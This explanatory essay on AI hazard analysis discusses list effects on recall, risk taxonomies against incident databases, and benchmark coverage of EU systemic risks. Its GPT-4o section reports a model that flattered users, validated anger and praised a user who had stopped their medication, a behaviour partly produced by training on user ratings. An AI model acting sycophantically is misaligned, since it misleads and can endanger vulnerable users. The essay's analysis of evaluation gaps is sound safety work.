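A list can remind people of things they had forgotten, but it also affects what they think the question means. *The Science of Asking Questions* (Schaeffer and Presser, 2003) uses the computer result as an example of this second effect. Someone who hears "important event" may think only of wars and assassinations until they see an invention on the list. Similarly, a team that takes "hazard" to mean attacks and software faults may never mention that staff are losing practice at judging refunds, although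 everyone would accept this as a hazard if the form listed it.

The survey experiments probably exaggerate how much a list would crowd out in a hazard analysis, because they asked for a single answer. Someone who chose the computer could not also choose the Vietnam War, whereas a hazard team can write down every hazard it thinks of. It is also hard to tell whether the open or closed version of an opinion question gives the truer answer. Kalton and Schuman mention indirect evidence that well-made closed questions sometimes do better, and Krosnick cites older studies in which open questions did. To find out whether a list makes people miss things they know, experimenters need a task with right answers.

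### Partial lists and memory

Memory experiments provide such a task, because the experimenter knows which words people studied. In 1968 Norman Slamecka gave people a list of words to learn and later showed some of them part of the list as a reminder. Surprisingly, the reminder made people worse at recalling the remaining words (Bjork, Bjork and Caughey, 2007). Psychologists call this part-list cueing.

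Wallner and Bäuml (2021), in *Self-paced part-list cuing*, repeated and extended the basic experiment with 144 German students. The students saw 24 unrelated nouns, did arithmetic for two minutes, and then had two minutes to recall 12 of the nouns from their first letters. A third got no further help, another third saw the other 12 nouns at the start of the recall period, and the rest could call up these 12 nouns whenever they liked. A second experiment, with another 144 students, offered these 12 nouns in three groups of four.

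| Share of the 12 nouns recalled | No reminder | Reminder at the start | Reminder when the student chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 49% | 37% | 47% |
| Second experiment | 52% | 42% | 52% |

Students who could choose waited about 50 seconds on average before asking for the first reminder. By then, a reminder could disrupt little further recall. Wallner and Bäuml tracked 48 other students who had no reminder, and they recalled 34 per cent of the nouns in the first 30 seconds, 43 per cent within a minute and only 49 per cent by the end. The late reminder neither measurably reduced recall nor improved it.

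Psychologists have three main explanations for why seeing some items from a list makes the others harder to recall. The items shown may keep coming to mind and block the rest. Silently repeating them may make the rest less accessible. Or they may disrupt the order in which a person would have recalled the list. Lehmer and Bäuml (2018) argue in *The Many Faces of Part-List Cuing* that the causes differ between situations, depending partly on how strongly people have linked the items in memory.

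Part-list cueing affects recall of general knowledge, which analysts rely on to find hazards, as well as recall of recently learned words. In 1968, John Brown found that people who had just read the names of 25 American states could name fewer of the other 25. A team that begins by reading ten familiar hazards of chatbots might likewise find it harder to think of others.

Partial lists can also help. Lehmer and Bäuml describe experiments in which a partial list of words improved people's recall of the rest when they were tested after 48 hours instead of a few minutes. The listed words probably reminded people of the situation in which they had learned all of them. A few reminders may similarly help someone recall the details of a system failure from last year, so they could be worth the risk.

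Other people's suggestions can have much the same effect as a partial list. Groups who recall a word list together remember more than any one member would alone, but less than the same number of people who work separately and pool their answers. Members of a HAZOP team hear each hazard as somebody proposes it, so the team might find more hazards if they first wrote their own lists. The loss from working together tends to disappear after a long delay, so it is probably smaller for old knowledge than for recent facts.

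### Copying from examples

Part-list cueing concerns things people already know, but hazard analysts also have to imagine failures that have not happened. In 1991, David Jansson and Steven Smith studied something closer to this by asking engineering students to design things such as a spill-proof coffee cup. Some students also saw a sample design with obvious faults. These students produced about as many designs as the others but included more of the sample's features, including its faults. For example, the instructions for the cup ruled out straws and mouthpieces, but the sample had both, and students who had seen it used them more often.

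Smith, Thomas Ward and Jay Schumacher found the same tendency in 1993 when they asked students to invent toys or creatures from another planet. Students who first saw sample creatures, all with four legs, antennae and a tail, drew more creatures with those features than students who saw no samples. In one experiment, asking students to make their ideas as different from the samples as they could did not reduce the copying.

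Examples changed the kind of ideas people had in both experiments, but neither experiment shows that they reduced the number. Counting the rows in a hazard table would therefore not reveal the problem. Suppose the shop's form begins with a worked example in which a stranger tricks the assistant into paying a refund. The team may fill the page with other tricks and feel productive, without considering honest customers whose refunds the assistant wrongly refuses. Copying the example does no harm if tricks are the main danger.

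### Searching for a named target

Analysts can also overlook something that is directly in front of them. Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe tested this in 2013 with 24 radiologists, who searched chest scans for lung nodules, small growths that can be a sign of cancer. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, about 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty radiologists did not report it. Eye-tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

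Every radiologist in the gorilla experiment had the same instruction, so it could not show how much naming the target contributed. The gorilla was also not a sign of disease. In 2021, Lauren Williams and colleagues addressed both problems by varying the instructions and using scans that contained real abnormalities. A mass in the breast was missed by 66 per cent of radiologists who were asked to find lung nodules, but by only 3 per cent of those asked to look for a broader range of abnormalities.

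This is some of the best evidence that a narrow search instruction can make experts miss an important finding that they have the skill to recognise. Similarly, a tester who reads the refund assistant's conversations only to check for leaked customer data could read a hundred in which the assistant talks customers out of a cash refund and not notice the pattern. However, the remedy in the radiology experiment was a broader instruction rather than no instruction.

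### What people leave out without a list

Working without a list also has drawbacks, because people can overlook things that matter to them. In 2008 Samuel Bond, Kurt Carlson and Ralph Keeney asked people to write down their objectives for an important personal decision, such as choosing an internship. The participants then saw a longer list and marked every objective that mattered to them. Across three studies, they had left out nearly half of the objectives they later marked, and they rated the missing ones about as important as those they had thought of. The researchers found the same pattern in a real decision at a technology company.

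Unaided answers are still useful. In *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, Geer (1991) tested critics' worry that people answering open questions would mention only whatever came to mind first, and found that the answers do, on balance, reflect people's important concerns. This is compatible with the earlier result, since people can volunteer important concerns and still leave out others that are just as important.

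A more serious objection is that some participants in the study of objectives may have marked "good location" just because it was listed and sounded reasonable. Schuman and Scott's respondents also chose listed items that they would hardly ever have volunteered, and it would be odd to treat this as distortion in their survey but as recovered knowledge in the study of objectives. Agreement with a listed item does not show whether the person had forgotten it or the list had suggested it.

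An older memory experiment can separate the two. In *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) tested 929 high-school students in Toronto. The students heard 12, 24 or 48 words grouped under headings such as "weapons" or "crimes". Half of them could see the headings while they recalled the words, and the other half had blank lines. On average, students with the headings recalled more words from all nine kinds of list, although one of the differences could have been due to chance. The largest gain was for 48 words under 48 headings, where average recall was 126 per cent higher with the headings, at more than 35 words compared with about 16.

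Guessing explains little of this. For 24 words under six headings, where the gain was small, students given the headings wrote down 3.1 more words on average, of which 1.7 were correct. Tulving and Pearlstone calculated that lucky guesses would have accounted for only about 0.16 correct words. The students had remembered the words but could not recall them without help. But the headings also led students to write down more words that fitted a heading but had not been on the list (2.6 on average, compared with 1.2). In a hazard analysis, these would be plausible entries that do not apply to the system.

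Headings also help people produce new ideas. In a 2010 follow-up, Bond, Carlson and Keeney tested several ways to get people to list more objectives. Showing category names increased the number of objectives without lowering their quality, while showing sample objectives helped less. Similarly, Hamit Coskun, Paul Paulus and colleagues found in 2000 that people had more ideas in brainstorming when they considered the parts of a topic one at a time than all at once.

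People can also name more items without a list if they try harder. Kalton and Schuman describe health surveys in which interviewers asked people to think carefully, commented on their answers and got them to sign a promise to be thorough. Together these measures increased the number of items in open answers by about a fifth. In the 2010 experiments on objectives, people also named more objectives after being told that they had missed important ones and challenged to find more.

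### When a list helps and when it hinders

Treating headings and examples separately resolves much of the apparent conflict between these results. Headings helped in the memory experiment and in the follow-up on objectives, whereas examples either reduced recall of other items, as in part-list cueing, or led people to copy them. Henry Roediger connected the two effects in 1973 using lists of words grouped into categories. One or two examples can remind people that a category exists, but further examples from the same category tend to reduce recall of its other members. The heading "ways an honest customer could lose money" is therefore likely to be a better prompt on the shop's form than five examples of wrongly refused refunds.

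Examples can also narrow a heading meant to be broad. Schaeffer and Presser point out that people who hear a question about health practitioners tend to think of doctors and forget visits to nurse practitioners. They report that asking separately about each member of a large and varied class of events produces more answers than asking one question with a few examples. Such a checklist reduces omissions because recognising something is easier than recalling it, but it can also produce too many answers because people report events from outside the period in question.

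The advantage of headings depends on having the right ones. Tulving and Pearlstone gave their students every heading, so every word on the list was covered. Most AI risk taxonomies that a company could borrow, however, leave out whole kinds of risk. The memory experiment does not show what would happen to words whose headings were missing, but studies of part-list cueing give some reason to fear that people would recall those words less often than if they had been given no headings at all.

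The best time to show a list depends on what is on it. Examples should probably come after a team has exhausted its own ideas, because reminders in Wallner and Bäuml's experiments did harm only when they came early. Similarly, Pew Research Center usually puts open questions about national problems near the beginning of its surveys, because people who have just answered closed questions on the same topic are much more likely to repeat ideas from them.

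The case for delaying headings is weaker. Tulving and Pearlstone gave everyone a second test with the headings visible. Students who had started with blank lines improved on nearly every kind of list, but they did not catch up on any of them with the students who had seen the headings from the start. Tulving and Pearlstone were wary of interpreting this, because the first test may have changed what the students remembered. The second score also left out words that students wrote down on the first test but forgot on the second, whereas a hazard team would still have those items on paper. A reasonable procedure would be a short period of free listing, then headings, then examples.

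Schaeffer and Presser give a question about vehicles that works in roughly this way. The interviewer asks how many vehicles somebody owns, sorts the answer into cars, trucks, motor scooters and motorcycles, and then asks about any type the person did not mention. A hazard team could use a taxonomy the same way, sorting its own hazards first and then looking at the empty categories. Somebody should check that the team completes the second step, because people may not use all the reminders available to them. In Wallner and Bäuml's second experiment, 47 of the 48 students who could choose opened the first pack of reminders, but only 25 opened all three.

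There is less evidence on whether a list should be labelled as incomplete. None of these experiments compared a list labelled as complete with one that lacked that label. Inviting people to add something had little effect in Schuman and Scott's survey, as did the warning in the car experiment. The warning about missing objectives worked better, probably because it came with a demand to produce more. Adding "This list may not be exhaustive" to the bottom of a form is therefore unlikely to change much, but adding "write down five hazards that are not on this list" might.

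### How closely the tasks resemble hazard analysis

The memory experiments are the furthest from the work of an AI hazard analyst. The students recalled fixed lists with correct answers and had only minutes to do it. In a long meeting, a suppressed idea has more time to come back. Whether it does may depend on how well the person knows the subject. According to Lehmer and Bäuml, when people had learned the words thoroughly and linked them together, the harm from a partial list disappeared once the list was removed, but it persisted when they had seen the words only once. An experienced security tester may therefore recover quickly from a partial list, while a shop manager who has just read an introduction to AI risks may not.

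The design experiments are more similar to hazard analysis because people had to invent something, but a student who draws an alien has no real system to check the idea against. The radiologists were professionals doing a familiar task, so their results probably apply fairly well to people who read logs or test results. They apply less well to the earlier stage, when a team imagines failures, because the breast mass was already in the scan and the radiologists only had to notice it.

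Writing down objectives is perhaps the nearest equivalent to that earlier stage, because people worked from their own knowledge, there was no fixed number of answers, and one of the cases was a real business decision. But people can read a list of objectives and decide which ones they hold, whereas they can't tell whether a hazard is real just by recognising it. Experiments on software inspection, in which people search a document for actual defects, are a closer match in this respect.

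## Listed risks compared with recorded incidents

Experiments can show that a list changes what people recall or notice. Researchers have also compared the lists people use at work with recorded incidents, to find out whether the lists leave out harms that AI systems have caused. The best-known source of incident records is the AI Incident Database, whose volunteer editors collect news reports about AI failures and group them by incident.

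### Developers, researchers and the news

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared risks named by developers, risks named by researchers, and actual harms. The developers' risks came from model cards (documents describing an AI model's purpose and limits) on the model-sharing website Hugging Face. The researchers' risks came from an early version of the MIT repository, which listed 967 risks from 43 frameworks. The harms were the 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of January 2025.

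Rao and colleagues searched 461,181 model cards for sections on topics such as risks, limitations, bias and misuse. They used GPT-4o, a language model, to turn each section into short risk statements and assign each statement to one of the seven MIT domains. GPT-4o sorted the incidents in the same way. People had already labelled the MIT risks by hand.

| MIT domain | Developers' risks | Researchers' risks | Incidents |
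|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | about 40%, combined with the next row | 27% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 37% | see above | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Human-computer interaction | under 1% | 7% | 2% |

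Developers wrote mostly about bias and technical failure, which also account for about half of the incidents. They seldom mentioned malicious use. Researchers wrote far more than developers about effects on society, which rarely appear among the incidents. Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups tend to overlook malicious use and misinformation, probably because these harms depend on human behaviour that is hard to predict.

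The gap between researchers and recorded incidents on malicious use looks small, at 17 per cent against 22, but it may be larger for particular kinds of misuse. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation make up 15 per cent of all incidents, and disinformation and surveillance another 7, so cyberattacks and weapons account for almost none. Yet in the later version of the MIT repository, far more frameworks cover cyberattacks and weapons than fraud. Researchers may therefore have written a good deal about malicious use but little about the kind most often recorded.

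Some developers' entries are also too vague to be of much use. One video model's card lists the risk as "outputs realistic faces". A reader who knows about deepfake scams can infer fraud from that phrase, but it doesn't specify a victim, a method or a harm to prevent.

### Templates that nobody filled in

Only 64,116 of the model cards, or 14 per cent, had a section on risks, and 52,983 of those sections were still the default template, a placeholder for the developer to fill in. Others only referred to a different card. Just 9,668 cards, about 2 per cent of the total, listed any risks, so counting section headings alone would overstate risk documentation almost sevenfold.

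Rao and colleagues also examined an older collection of 32,111 cards from 2022. Of these, 4,179 (13 per cent) named risks, and fewer than one in ten risk sections were empty. By 2024 more than twice as many cards named risks, but the number of cards had grown fourteenfold. They suspect that many newer models are variants of older ones and reuse their risk sections. Software that inserts a template whenever somebody uploads a model could also explain the empty sections.

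These numbers are not evidence that the template discouraged anyone. Without it, most of the 52,983 cards would probably have had no risk section, and some of the models may be private experiments that nobody else uses. But a heading clearly does little when nobody requires an answer. The printed causes on the Risø team's forms worked much better, perhaps because the team had to go through them in a meeting. If the shop's managers want a hazard form for their refund assistant, they should also decide who will read it and send it back if it is blank.

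### Technical failures filed under bias

Rao and colleagues then sorted the same developers' risks into Weidinger and colleagues' six categories, which do not include technical failure. More than 62 per cent of the risks fell under "representation and toxicity", compared with 44 per cent under the closest MIT heading. Rao and colleagues explain that this category includes some risks that did not clearly fit any of the six.

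Under the MIT taxonomy, 37 per cent of the risks were technical failures. If the other risks kept their categories, about half of these failures (roughly 18 percentage points) moved to representation and toxicity, and the rest moved to the other five categories. A complaint that a model cannot handle texts longer than 128 tokens, for example, might count as a concern about bias. A manager who saw only the reclassified risks would think developers worry about little besides bias, and might pay for bias tests when many of the models need better engineering.

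The result resembles the car experiment, in which students attributed most of the missing branches' delays to the branches they could still see. The language model had even less choice than the students, because its instructions required it to pick one of the six categories and offered no "other". An "other" category would at least have made the problem visible. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that a taxonomy based on AI methods and designed before transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". That would be a poor classification, but anyone reading it would see that it needed new categories.

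### Other ways of sorting incidents

Incident counts depend on the categories too. In *Decoding Real-World Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (2024), Velázquez and colleagues used a language model to sort 639 incidents from the same database into the six categories that include none for technical failure. The most common harms concerned human autonomy and integrity, followed by representation and toxicity. In the later count, only 2 per cent of incidents fell under human-computer interaction, the domain that covers loss of autonomy in the MIT taxonomy. That count included 230 more incidents, too few to explain such a drop, so many of the autonomy harms must have gone under other MIT headings.

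For *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025), two of the researchers coded 499 incidents by hand and discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus. The incidents involved AI that produces text, images, audio or video. Each could be assigned up to two harms and as many causes as applied. Malicious use was the most common cause, with 198 incidents, compared with 86 for problematic data collection and 56 for false statements by the model.

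Both studies found that autonomy harms were the most common, but these harms probably came from different kinds of events. In Li and colleagues' data, they came mostly from malicious use, largely deepfake impersonations, whereas Velázquez and colleagues found that most harms were not malicious. Velázquez and colleagues also found that the great majority of incidents harmed the person using the system, while Li and colleagues found that most harmed somebody else, such as the subject of a fake video. Li and colleagues attribute these differences to generative AI, which seems plausible, although the coding methods also differed.

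The evidence on malicious use is more consistent. It is a large category in the counts by Rao and colleagues and by Li and colleagues. It also accounts for 283 of 988 incidents (29 per cent) on the AI Incident Database's page on the MIT taxonomy, where a different language-model system produced the labels. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, most recent incidents in this domain are frauds, scams or targeted attacks. The conclusion that fraud is common among reported incidents therefore does not depend on one team's classification.

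Smaller differences are less reliable. The database's page lists 219 incidents (22 per cent) under discrimination and toxicity, whereas Rao and colleagues report 27 per cent of 869, or about 235. The number fell although the database had grown, so the two systems must have sorted some of the same incidents differently. Part of the problem is that each incident gets only one domain, even if it belongs in several. *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) also mentions this limit when it warns against direct comparisons between MIT's collections.

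Rao and colleagues tested their language model's sorting on the MIT risks, and it matched the human labels 83 per cent of the time. The mistakes were uneven. The model put 32 risks under malicious use and 26 under misinformation that people had placed elsewhere. Rao and colleagues argue, reasonably, that many of these placements are defensible. But in their table, the researchers' column relies on human labels and the incidents column on the language model. If the model puts too many items under malicious use, by about 3 percentage points, that would explain more than half of the five-point gap between researchers and incidents. It could not explain the 18-point gap between developers and incidents, and a language model sorted both of those columns.

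### How a harm becomes an incident

A harm enters these databases only if somebody reports it, and usually only if a journalist writes about it. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, note the criticism that this limits what people can learn from the AI Incident Database about failures in how organisations use AI. Press coverage favours dramatic events that are easy to explain, such as a deepfake of a company's chief executive. Li and colleagues suspect that problems companies find during development seldom become public, and that people who use AI at work or university without permission tend to hide it.

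Slow harms are the hardest to record. The two databases that Li and colleagues used define an incident as a single event, so a gradual loss of critical thinking or a rise in carbon emissions does not clearly fit. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, no year has more than three incidents in the socioeconomic and environmental domain. We would expect so few if such harms were rare, but also if they were common and nobody could date them. Either way, the database would not show that the shop's staff had lost practice at judging refunds.

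Rao and colleagues accept this point. They treat researchers' interest in socioeconomic harm as forward-looking rather than misplaced, because systemic harms take longer to appear and are harder to trace. This is reasonable, but it means they read a surplus of incidents as a blind spot in the lists and a surplus of listed risks as foresight. Justifying this difference requires knowing how the press works, which the numbers alone don't show.

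Even when journalists report a harm, database editors have to decide how many incidents to record. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and many children went into foster care. Nobody can say exactly when the harm began or ended, and editors could record it as one incident or as a separate incident for each family. If they record one, the scandal adds no more to the incident count than a single fake video does.

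Searches for harm to workers show how much the results depend on a database's labels. The AI Incident Database had no direct way to filter for workers, so Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, used a keyword search and a good deal of judgement to find 57 labour-related incidents among the 721 then recorded. The OECD's monitor, which groups news reports automatically and has a label for affected workers, returned 600 incidents for the United States alone over 19 months. The figures are not directly comparable, because the monitor also includes future threats (35 per cent of those 600). Still, a policymaker who used only the AI Incident Database could easily conclude that AI seldom harms workers.

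The mix of incidents also changes over time. Booth (2026) wrote in *TIME* that reports of AI incidents rose by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, with a steady rise in cases such as deepfake scams. Many of the model cards and research frameworks are older than many of the incidents, so some of the apparent blind spots may be types of incident that were still rare when the documents were written. Developers responded to some extent, as the share of malicious use among the risks they listed roughly quadrupled between 2022 and 2024.

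### Shares and attention

Malicious use makes up 4 per cent of the risks developers list and 22 per cent of recorded incidents, but this difference doesn't show that developers pay it too little attention. A good list of risks need not match how often incidents occur. A shop needs only one row for deepfake scams, whether it expects one a year or a thousand. If its team then adds ten rows about software faults, scams make up a smaller share of the list, even though the list still covers them.

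Counting mentions instead of shares would not help, because copying produces much of the model-card total. Rao and colleagues say that their comparison counts all 37,401 mentions of risks in the model cards, including duplicates, and 96 per cent of the risk sections were exact duplicates. About 1,500 of those mentions (four per cent) concern malicious use, compared with about 160 in the MIT repository, which would make developers look roughly nine times as attentive to it as researchers. Oddly, the main shares are the same as those Rao and colleagues give for their catalogue of 2,863 unique risks, so it is not clear how much the duplicates affected the table.

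The model cards and the incidents also cover different systems. Language models make up 62 per cent of the models on Hugging Face, whereas the incidents include self-driving cars, image searches and a warehouse robot that burst a can of bear spray. The developer of a translation model has no reason to list road accidents on its card. It would be fairer to compare each incident with what the responsible developer had written about that system.

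### Occupation, interest and lists

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, came close to such a comparison. They matched 1,901 incidents with the risks that the companies involved had disclosed to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which requires publicly traded companies to tell investors about important risks. For each incident, they checked whether the company had named that type of risk before the incident or in its next report. In half the cases, the company had done neither.

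Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67 per cent of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2 per cent of harms to society, such as disinformation and concentrated power. For example, Alphabet had warned of the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not of the type involved when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 per cent.

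Differences between companies do not explain this gap. Among the 13 companies that had incidents of both kinds, the share of risks disclosed in advance was still 52 percentage points higher for system failures than for harms to society. Allmendinger and colleagues also shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents within the same year, to simulate disclosure that had no connection with the kind of harm. Companies would then have disclosed 29 per cent of the harms to society in advance, but they actually disclosed 1 per cent.

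The most likely explanation is the companies' own interest. The legal test is what a reasonable investor would consider important, and a harm that falls on everyone seldom leads to a lawsuit or a fine. The companies may know about such harms and leave them out because nobody asked about them. Omissions from model cards are ambiguous in the same way. A developer may leave out fraud because it didn't think of it, because it looks bad, or because it sees prevention as the deployer's job.

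Occupation probably explains much of the contrast in Rao and colleagues' table too. Developers test models and see wrong answers and biased outputs, while many researchers write for policymakers and think about society. These differences would exist even if neither group had used a taxonomy. The researchers' risks came from taxonomies and similar frameworks, yet misinformation made up a smaller share of them than of the risks in the model cards.

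Companies do not seem to update their lists quickly after incidents either. When a company had not disclosed a type of risk before an incident, it did so afterwards in only 9 per cent of cases. Many companies made larger changes at about the same time, after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Companies had not disclosed the relevant risk for 85 per cent of incidents involving demeaning or toxic content before 2024, but for only 3 per cent since. For harms to society, the figure fell only from 99 per cent to 96 per cent.

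The evidence about lists themselves is narrower. The sorting experiment shows that risks can end up under the wrong heading when a category is missing, and the empty templates show that many people can leave a prompt unanswered. Neither shows that a different form would have made developers think of fraud. Rao and colleagues recommend that developers use risk taxonomies as "cheatsheets", which is worth trying, but they did not test it. Hugging Face could test it fairly easily by randomly assigning one of several templates to each new model and comparing what the developers write.

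## Evaluation checklists and the failures they did not track

AI companies also use lists to decide whether a model is ready for release. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had done well in most of the company's tests. It withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a behaviour known as sycophancy. OpenAI then explained publicly what it had tested before the launch and why it went ahead.

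### An update that passed its tests

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several kinds of checks. Offline evaluations tested the model on stored sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Safety evaluations dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, but also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. The company also checked whether its most advanced models could help with cyberattacks or bioweapons. Experienced staff talked to each new model in what they informally called "vibe checks". A small number of users tried the model in an A/B test, which compares two versions by measures such as thumbs-up ratings.

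The offline evaluations of the April update generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. No deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on these impressions. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

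OpenAI began launching the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday the company began to restore the previous version. According to OpenAI, the update had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In an example from Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a user reported stopping their medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT praised them for speaking the truth. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a problem lasting only a few days could affect many people.

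### Noticing a problem without a measure for it

The automated tests did not detect sycophancy because none of them measured it. The testers noticed that something seemed off, but they had no agreed way to score it, so their impression carried little weight against the numerical test results. A new test can measure sycophancy, but giving testers' impressions proper weight also requires a rule about what happens when a tester objects.

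OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. OpenAI was also researching related issues such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made this part of its launch process. Georgetown Law points out that public datasets for testing sycophancy existed too. A longer taxonomy would not have helped much, because OpenAI already knew about the concern but had not turned it into a test that could affect the launch decision.

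The A/B test had a different fault. It may have counted sycophancy in the update's favour, because people often like to hear that they are right, and a more agreeable model can therefore get better ratings. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the update, and believes this helped weaken the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Testing the update with the same kind of rating was hardly an independent check. The shop would have a similar problem if it judged its refund assistant by customer satisfaction, because an assistant that paid every refund requested would probably score very well.

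A sycophancy test might not have stopped the launch either. OpenAI already had some tests for deception and hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact), but it used them more to track overall progress than to block a launch. If it had treated a poor sycophancy score the same way, it might still have gone ahead because of the favourable A/B results.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. It also promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to add an optional trial phase for users who wanted to give feedback before a launch. The promise about qualitative evidence is probably the most important change, because it could help even with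 a problem that nobody has a test for yet. But Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for outside verification.

Hindsight can make the testers' warning seem stronger than it was. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and in its account it does not say how often testers had misgivings about the ones that turned out well. Their unease in April was weak evidence if they disliked something about every update, but much stronger if they had seldom objected before. A company could learn how much weight to give its testers' objections by recording them before each launch and comparing them with what happens afterwards.

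### Which risks the benchmark questions cover

OpenAI's offline evaluations were mostly its own, but developers also report results on public benchmarks, standard sets of questions that anyone can use to compare models. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined how well such benchmarks cover the risks that concern European regulators. The researchers first reviewed the public documents of five leading developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google. All five reported results on MMLU, which has exam-style questions on 57 subjects. Only two reported results on BBQ, a test of social bias, and only two on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods.

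Prandi and colleagues then selected six benchmarks containing 194,955 questions. Five came from the developers' documents, and the sixth was Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert questions. The EU Code of Practice lists 13 capabilities (things a model can do) and nine propensities (things it tends to do) that matter for systemic risk. Human experts labelled 597 of the questions with every capability and propensity each one tested. The researchers compared three language models with the experts and used the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label the whole collection. Its agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

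The table gives the three largest categories, some of the smallest and all those with no questions. The shares total more than 100 per cent because one question can have several labels.

| Capability or propensity | Questions | Share of all questions | Average share across the six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 | 54% | 61.6% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 29% | 17.2% |
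| Lack of performance reliability | 36,258 | 19% | 31.2% |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 | 0.01% | 0.004% |
| Autonomy | 5 | 0.003% | 0.002% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 | 0 | 0 |
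| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mis-coordination or conflict with other AI systems | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column gives each benchmark equal weight, so that MMLU, with 115,700 questions, does not outweigh TruthfulQA, with 790. This changes the order of the categories because BBQ alone supplies about 96 per cent of the questions on bias, but hallucination ranks first either way. Both categories about interactions between AI systems are empty, and few of the risk frameworks in the MIT repository cover multi-agent risks either.

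The benchmarks test less than some of the large numbers suggest. MMLU accounts for more than 88,000 of the questions on hallucination, mainly because a wrong answer to an exam question counts as a false statement. But a student who gets a chemistry question wrong may just not know chemistry. Prandi and colleagues accept that counting wrong answers this way mixes up ignorance with the more dangerous habit of making things up.

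The problem gets worse when the categories are grouped under the Code's four named risks. Harmful manipulation then includes the questions on hallucination and bias, which gives it a coverage of 88 per cent, compared with 0.4 per cent for loss of control. Only 642 of the roughly 170,000 questions counted under manipulation concern manipulation itself, so a company could put its model through all of them and learn very little about whether the model manipulates people.

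The small numbers, however, probably make the gaps look worse than they are. Prandi and colleagues left SecureBio's biosecurity tests out of their six benchmarks, although they found that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported results on them. They also left out tests of coding, some of which might have given some evidence of a model's ability to do AI research. The experts labelled only 597 questions, so they would have seen hardly any from the rarest categories, and nobody knows how accurately the language model recognised those.

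Counting questions is also a poor way to measure attention to dangerous capabilities. An exercise in which a model spends hours trying to break into a simulated company network may add only one item to the count, yet it provides more evidence about cyber risk than a thousand multiple-choice questions. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies commission specialised and often confidential tests from outside groups such as METR and Apollo, but argue that the public cannot use confidential tests to hold a company to account. Their point about public evidence is fair, but it does not show that developers leave these risks untested.

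### A dashboard built on four risks

Researchers can also start from the risks and look for tests that fit them. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) did this in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* for the four risks the EU Code names. They used the MIT repository to link benchmarks to harms and harms to the four risks, then chose the benchmarks they thought gave the clearest evidence. Their public dashboard grades 18 models on 1,188 questions from 19 benchmarks. It has a separate row for loss of control, which the collection used for *Bench-2-CoP* hardly covers.

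The researchers reword each question in several ways and also place it in a simulated work setting, with documents, an earlier conversation and some pressure to complete a task. The dashboard counts answers to these versions but not to the original questions, which the model may have seen in training. Users can view either a model's average result or its worst result on each question. The models' scores are 14 to 37 points lower on the worst-case measure, so a respectable average can hide a good deal of bad behaviour.

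Users can also decide how much a model's general ability should count against it. If s is the safety score, c is a measure of capability and w is the weight that the user gives to capability, the result is

score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

A model with a safety score of 80 and a capability of 60 gets 80 when the weight w is 0, about 57 when it is 0.5, and 40 when it is 1. A second model with a safety score of 70 and a capability of 30 gets 70 at every weight, so it overtakes the first as the weight rises. Neither ranking is wrong, but they measure different things, so it is useful that readers can see the choice of weight.

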